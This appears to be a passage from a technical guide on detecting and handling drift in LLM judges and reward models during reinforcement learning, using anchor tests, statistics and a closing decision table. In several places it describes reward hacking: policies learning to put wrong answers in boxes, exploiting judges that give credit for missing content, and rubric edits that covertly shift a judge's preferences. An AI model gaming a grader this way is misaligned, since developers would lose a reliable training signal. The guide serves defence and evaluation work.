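Suppose 60 of 100 responses are correct, and the grader gives the correct ones 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.1. Its average score is 0.58, which is 0.02 below the true accuracy. Later, 60 of 100 responses are again correct, but the grader gives the correct ones 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.25. The average is still 0.58, but the grader now separates good answers from bad ones less clearly. A team should therefore track the average scores of correct and incorrect responses separately.

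The test should also check how the grader ranks answers within each group, because GRPO learns from that order. In groups where only one of the eight answers was correct, the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. This is a useful signal, but in about two out of five of these groups, the policy still learned most strongly from a wrong answer.

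The sampling method can also change the result. In Wang's study, after 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on the test problems had risen by 13 percentage points when it sampled answers at random, but by only 0.4 when it used greedy decoding. Its random samples had become more like the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. The same happened when the answer key supplied the reward, so this wasn't a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. Labeling training samples is the right way to check the grader, but a team that wants to know whether the policy has improved should also label its greedy answers.

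#### How many labels a team needs

Few teams can label 256 responses at every step by hand. The published figures for the calibrated judge imply that the difference between its score and the correct label had a standard deviation of about 0.27. If each labelled response answers a different prompt, detecting a change of 0.10 in the gap between two checkpoints, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes

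n = 2 × (2.80 × 0.27 / 0.10)² ≈ 114 labels at each checkpoint

Detecting a change of 0.05 takes four times as many. A less accurate grader would need more labels, because its errors vary more.

Labels can also arrive continuously. Kleinkop and colleagues' PromptOps system for deployed chatbot judges calculates the judge's average error over a window of the most recent labelled cases. When the error reaches a set limit, the system rewrites the judge's prompt and starts a new window. During training, the same error calculation would detect a frozen grader that was becoming less accurate on the policy's latest responses.

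Kleinkop and colleagues ran their experiments on streams of 500 conversation turns that already had human ratings. They acknowledge that in practice ratings would be slower, fewer and less consistent. Each rewrite also changes the grader and so requires another anchor test.

### Scoring the same responses with another grader

If a team retrains its grader during the run and saves the old version, it can score the policy's latest responses with both and calculate the grader term directly. In the painkiller example, this comparison would reveal a new grader that passes wrong doses, even though no anchor contains one. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, and it can't reveal a mistake that both make.

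A second judge that had no part in training can sometimes find such mistakes. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used one after training a 4-billion-parameter policy to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward by marking about seven criteria per prompt. The table gives the average rubric score on 81 prompts not used in training.

| Judge | Responses | Gain over the starting policy | p-value |
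|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (used in training) | Original samples | +0.039 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | New samples from both policies | +0.023 | 0.243 |

The smaller gain might mean that the policy had partly learned to produce responses that Gemini scores highly. But the second judge scored newly generated responses, so the judge and the responses both changed. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

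Another complication is that they evaluated ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts and reported the one with the highest score. Part of its lead was probably luck in those particular samples, so the lead would likely shrink with new samples, even if Gemini scored those too.

Scoring the original responses with GPT-5.4-mini would isolate the effect of the judge. This would take about 1,200 calls, with 81 responses from each policy and one call per criterion. Scoring the new responses with Gemini as well would show how much of the difference came from sampling.

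#### How independent the second judge is

The second judge is only useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Wang tested this by having Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that had fooled three of the Qwen judges. On Wang's scale, 0 means Llama accepted these answers no more often than it accepted the starting policy's wrong answers, and 1 means it accepted all of them.

Answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Those that had fooled the Qwen2.5-3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. A judge from another family would therefore have caught many of these answers, but it would have shared some of the Qwen judges' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that combining several reward models reduces this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Disagreement between two judges is a good reason to ask human raters,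 but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

### Rewording old anchors and adding new ones

A fixed anchor tests the grader on only one wording of a response. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not have changed which response was better, including paraphrasing, adding typos and changing the formatting.

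In the original mathematics pairs, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at mathematics came from favoring boxed answers. If the original pairs were the anchors, a frozen reward model would score over 95% at every checkpoint, even if the policy had learned to put wrong answers in boxes.

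A team can run this check before training starts by writing one or more paraphrases of each anchor, having someone confirm that the meaning is the same, and scoring the paraphrases alongside the originals. Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings because rewording a response can reasonably change its score for style. For the same reason, the team should give both responses in a pair the same kind of rewrite.

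Paraphrases are also useful when the grader is retrained. If their scores shift but those of the original anchors don't, the anchors may have leaked into the grader's training data. But a paraphrase of an early response makes the same claims and mistakes as the original, so it can't show how the grader scores the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write.

To cover new responses, the team has to add anchors during the run, keep the old ones, and have each new version of the grader score every batch of anchors. Suppose the team saves 30 responses at the start, 30 at checkpoint 4 and 30 at checkpoint 8. The invented scores below compare the graders from checkpoints 8 and 10.

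| When the policy wrote the responses | Score from checkpoint 8's grader | Score from checkpoint 10's grader | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.58 | 0.61 | +0.03 |
| Checkpoint 8 | 0.66 | 0.76 | +0.10 |

The grader's scores on the original anchors haven't changed, but it has become more lenient towards recent responses. Both versions of the grader scored the same text in each row, so improvement in the policy can't explain the shifts.

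If the grader were frozen, every shift would be zero, and the new batches would help only if people labelled them. If human raters gave the three batches average scores of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.58, checkpoint 8's grader would, on average, score the earliest responses accurately but overrate the latest by 0.08.

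## How to read a detected change and decide what to do

In the last example, checkpoint 8's grader overrated the latest responses by 0.08. If the team retrains the grader to remove this error, those responses will score lower, and the anchor test will show a change. A better grader has to give different scores wherever the old one was wrong, so a detected change may be an improvement. Before deciding what to do, the team has to find out whether the new scores are more accurate.

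### Counting corrections and new errors

Suppose a team has 100 anchor pairs, each with a human label for the better response. The old grader's verdict matches the label in 80 pairs and the new grader's in 84. Every changed verdict is either a correction (the old grader was wrong and the new one is right) or a new error (the reverse). The new grader is right on four more pairs, so there are four more corrections than new errors. The old grader made 20 mistakes, so there can be at most 20 corrections and 16 new errors.

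| Corrections | New errors | Changed verdicts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 16 | 36 | 0.62 |

Accuracy is 84% in every row, but the consequences for training differ. In the first row, the new grader is at least as good as the old one on every pair. In the last row, it prefers the worse response in 16 pairs that the old grader got right. If those worse responses share a feature, such as a confident tone, the policy could learn to produce more responses with that feature. The team should count corrections and new errors separately, and read both.

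The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the changed verdicts. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if corrections and new errors were equally likely. None of the three rows is good evidence that the new grader would do better on other pairs. If 1,000 pairs produced 100 corrections and 60 new errors, the p-value would be about 0.002.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, applied this test to 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of LLM judges, using fixed, labelled pairs and no policy training. After correction for multiple tests, only two differences were significant, both from replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 4-billion-parameter one. The other results don't show that the judges stayed the same, because the errors a new judge fixes can be offset by new ones it makes.

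#### What to do without labels

Without reference labels, a team might know that 16 of 100 verdicts had changed, but not whether the changes were corrections, new errors or a mixture. To find out, people need to label only the 16 changed pairs, without knowing which grader preferred which response. The other 84 can be skipped because unchanged verdicts affect both graders' accuracy equally. The labels give the difference in accuracy between the graders, but not the accuracy of either one.

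Agreement among several LLM judges is a poor substitute for these labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score existing benchmark responses, found the parts of each rubric on which they disagreed most, and had a language model clarify the wording. On news summaries, the clearer rubric raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the study's criteria for an effect.

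### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They ran 16 of the judges several times on the same items to see how consistent the verdicts were. They also showed each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge should favour the first response as often as the second. They measured position bias as how far the first response's share of verdicts was from one half.

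| Judge | Agreement between repeated runs | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

A judge can repeat the same mistake with almost perfect consistency. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 16 judges, but it had the largest position bias of all 21. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the labels was the third lowest. These results come from repeated runs of unchanged judges, so they don't measure drift during training.

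A judge's verdicts can also be consistent because the criterion has little effect on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and responses the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped in one set of pairs and 32.2% in another. A team could run this test on a few anchors before training starts. If the verdicts stay the same when the criterion is reversed, their stability later in the run isn't evidence that the judge is applying the rubric.

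The choice of labelled items can determine whether an update looks worthwhile. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 had the same Cohen's kappa, 0.451, on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences. On JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness, kappa rose from 0.309 with GPT-4o to 0.487 with GPT-4.1. A team with only preference labels would have missed this large gain.

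### When people change their standards

The reference labels stay fixed, but the people who supplied them may later judge responses differently. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers call this change "criteria drift".

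Some participants added criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

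This was a small study with sessions of about an hour, and no model was training on the grades. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would not have settled the participants' criteria, because participants were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw. If so, the problem could be worse in reinforcement learning, where the outputs keep changing.

Suppose raters at first pass any answer about a painkiller that states the correct maximum dose. After reading hundreds of answers that leave the dose until the last paragraph, they decide the dose must come first. A grader retrained on their recent judgments would fail some anchors labeled "pass" under the old standard, and the team would count these verdicts as new errors.

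Relabelling can reveal this. In the middle row of the 100-pair table, suppose raters reverse the labels of five of the six new errors and confirm all the other labels. Those five errors become corrections, so the old grader's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 and the new one's rises from 84 to 89. The raters must relabel all the pairs, or a random sample, without seeing the old labels or either grader's verdict. If they reconsidered only the six apparent errors, any changed label would favour the new grader.

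The team should keep both sets of labels, with dates, because the newer standard isn't necessarily the better one. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing what the model could produce. Raters who read a policy's padded answers every day might similarly get used to padding. Relabelling shows that people's standards have changed, but the developers still have to decide which standard the policy should learn.

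Some labels are a weak guide to the quality they are meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring methods that could not detect that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, but the result is a reason to check whether a simple feature such as length predicts the anchor labels.

### How anchors lose their value

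Anchors are useful only as long as a grader's results on them resemble its results on other responses. The reserve set described earlier can show when they no longer do, for instance because some anchors have leaked into the grader's training data. These figures are invented:

| Grader | Correct on 100 main anchor pairs | Correct on 100 reserve pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 81 |
| New | 96 | 82 |

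Most of the 16-point gain on the main set is absent from the reserve set, so it probably doesn't apply to other responses either. A reserve set of only 40 pairs can miss a milder leak, because the standard error is 6 percentage points at an accuracy of about 80%.

Using anchors to choose between graders also makes the anchors a less fair test of the chosen grader. If ten graders each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best result on 100 anchors will be about 86% on average. Real candidates share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. The same thing happens gradually if a team rejects every update that moves the anchor scores. After several rounds, it will have selected graders that look stable on the anchors but may have changed how they score other examples.

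In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of a language model that helps run group discussions, the judge's first rubric agreed with human annotators at a kappa of only 0.29. The researchers compared cases of agreement and disagreement and noticed that annotators considered the state of the conversation before judging any action. A rubric that made this explicit reached 0.70 on 50 decision points. Studying disagreements can reveal a missing criterion in this way, but the revised rubric may fit the studied cases better than others, so the gain should be measured on new cases.

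Good results on one set of examples don't rule out changes in how the grader scores others. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that rubric edits could preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark while shifting its preferences in a chosen direction on other responses. Policies trained on those preferences picked up the same shift.

A grader might also recognise the anchors. A hosted judge may have been trained on public benchmark items, or the test requests may have a distinctive format. A reserve set from the same benchmark, sent in the same format, would have the same problem. Teams can reduce the risk by writing private anchors and mixing them with ordinary scoring requests.

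### Choosing a response

#### Accept the update

The case for accepting an update to the grader is strongest when corrections clearly outnumber new errors on both the main and reserve sets, and the new errors have no common pattern. J-Zero's policy, for example, did better when its Judge kept training. The main disadvantage of accepting an update is that mean reward before and after it is no longer comparable, although linking can sometimes make the logged values comparable again.

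*MetaRubric* has an explicit rule for accepting changes to a rubric. After each stage of training, a language model may propose one revision to a criterion, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The revision has to pass two checks:

- On 20 held-out cases, it must raise the judge's agreement with a reference panel by more than 0.02. The model that proposes the revision never sees these responses or the panel's verdicts.
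- A separate review must confirm that the revision preserves the original requirement.

If either check fails, the old wording stays. Hiding the test cases from the proposer is sound, but the threshold is low for so few cases. If each case contributed one verdict, a single net correction would raise agreement by 0.05. A useless rewording that changed three verdicts at random would pass the first check half the time.

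The reference panel also uses the same model as the training judge, GPT-5.4-mini, so the two may share mistakes. Because the panel applies the original criteria, a team following the rule can clarify the starting standard but can't adopt a new one, even if people have changed their minds for good reasons. A team that copies the design should use human labels, include more cases, and draw new ones for each decision.

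#### Reject the update

Rejecting an update keeps rewards comparable and takes little effort if the old grader still works. It makes sense when new errors outnumber corrections, or when a few new errors share a pattern that the policy could exploit. But the old grader's mistakes remain, and rejecting every update amounts to freezing the grader. If the provider has already withdrawn the old grader, a team that rejects the update has to find a replacement and run the same tests on it.

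While the evidence is unclear, the team can keep using the old grader and collect more labels. The new grader can also score the same responses without affecting the policy.

#### Retrain with anchors in the loss

A reward model that has lost accuracy on anchor pairs can train on them along with its new data, minimising

L = L(new) + λ × L(anchors)

where L(new) and L(anchors) are the preference losses on the two sets of pairs and λ sets the weight of the anchors. The team should use the human labels as targets. Using the old grader's scores would also teach the new grader the old one's 20 mistakes.

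This is a direct way to recover a standard that retraining has weakened. However, the anchors in the loss can no longer be used to test the grader, so the team needs other test items. A large λ can also preserve outdated labels.

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a frozen model instead of fixed examples to constrain a changing grader. The grader, STEP-GRM, is the model being trained. It writes criteria for comparing two responses, gives a verdict on each criterion, and then states an overall preference. The frozen model, called the probe, sees both responses and one criterion at a time, but not the grader's other verdicts or its overall preference. The grader earns extra reward for agreeing with the probe. If it agrees on four of five criteria, that part of the reward is 0.8.

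The researchers froze the probe so the two models couldn't adapt to each other. They then tested several versions of the grader against references derived from human feedback.

| Version of the grader | Overall preferences correct | Criterion verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Reward for overall preference only | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Reward for agreement with the probe as well | 76.15% | 63.37% |
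| Full method, with guidance from reference rubrics | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Without the probe, the grader got better at choosing the better response but worse at judging individual criteria. A team with labels only for overall preferences would have accepted that update. The decline would matter most in a training run that rewards the policy criterion by criterion.

Like any frozen grader, the probe has mistakes that persist, and the model in training can learn them. A large Qwen model produced the probe's training labels, and another Qwen model prepared the references and calculated the criterion-level results, so human raters should check the gain. Once the probe is part of the reward, agreement with it is no longer an independent test.

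#### Freeze the grader

Freezing the grader prevents changes in its standards from contributing to later changes in mean reward, and makes the run easier to repeat. It is a reasonable choice for a short run with a grader that has done well on labelled responses. The risk is that the policy will exploit a grading mistake that nobody is correcting.

*MetaRubric* reports such a case. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical conversations with a fixed rubric and either of two judges. The reward rose with both judges, while scores from three stronger models on separate prompts fell. To find out why, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and deleted the information or action that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of its original credit, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. Freezing a judge with this fault would preserve the fault for the whole run.

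#### Return to an earlier policy checkpoint

The policy keeps what it learned from a bad grader even after the grader is replaced. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes that learning, but it also discards any useful learning since then and wastes the computing time. The team should choose the checkpoint using human labels or another outside measure, because the reward may have been rising as the responses got worse. It also has to repair the grader before training resumes, or the policy may learn the same behaviour again.

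Before returning to an earlier checkpoint, the team can estimate how much the faulty grader affected training. It scores saved training responses with the repaired grader, recalculates their advantages, and counts how many change sign. If few do, continuing from the current checkpoint will probably take less compute than retraining from the earlier one.

Restarting training with the latest grader may not help. *MetaRubric* trained a new policy from the beginning with the final rubric. That policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.02 for the original run with its changing rubric, 10.56 for ordinary training with a static judge, and 8.83 for the untrained model. A rubric suited to a late policy may work poorly for an early one, although each figure comes from a single run.

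### A decision table

The table combines the anchor results with a check of the grader against human labels on the policy's current responses. In the table, "change" means a change larger than the noise.

| Anchor results | Grader's accuracy on current responses | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Still good | No sign of a problem | Continue, and keep labelling new samples |
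| No change | Getting worse | The policy has found responses that the grader overrates | Pause, repair the grader with labelled current responses, and consider an earlier policy checkpoint |
| Scores shift but their order stays the same | Ranking still good | A change in severity | Accept if training uses only relative scores; otherwise check cut-offs, ties and the balance between criteria |
| Mostly corrections, on the reserve set too | Better | The grader has improved | Accept, and save the old grader |
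| Mostly corrections | Worse | The anchors don't cover the new responses | Reject, and add labelled current responses to the anchors |
| Mostly new errors | Worse | The grader has deteriorated | Reject, or retrain with some anchors in the loss; go back if the policy has already learned from the errors |
| Mostly new errors | Better | Human standards have changed, or the grader has lost accuracy on older kinds of response | Relabel the anchors blind, then accept or retrain |
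| Better on the main set but not on the reserve | Not yet known | The main anchors have leaked, or the team has overused them | Keep the old grader and build a new anchor set |
| Many changes, but no labels | Not yet known | Corrections, new errors or both | Keep the old grader while people label the changed verdicts |
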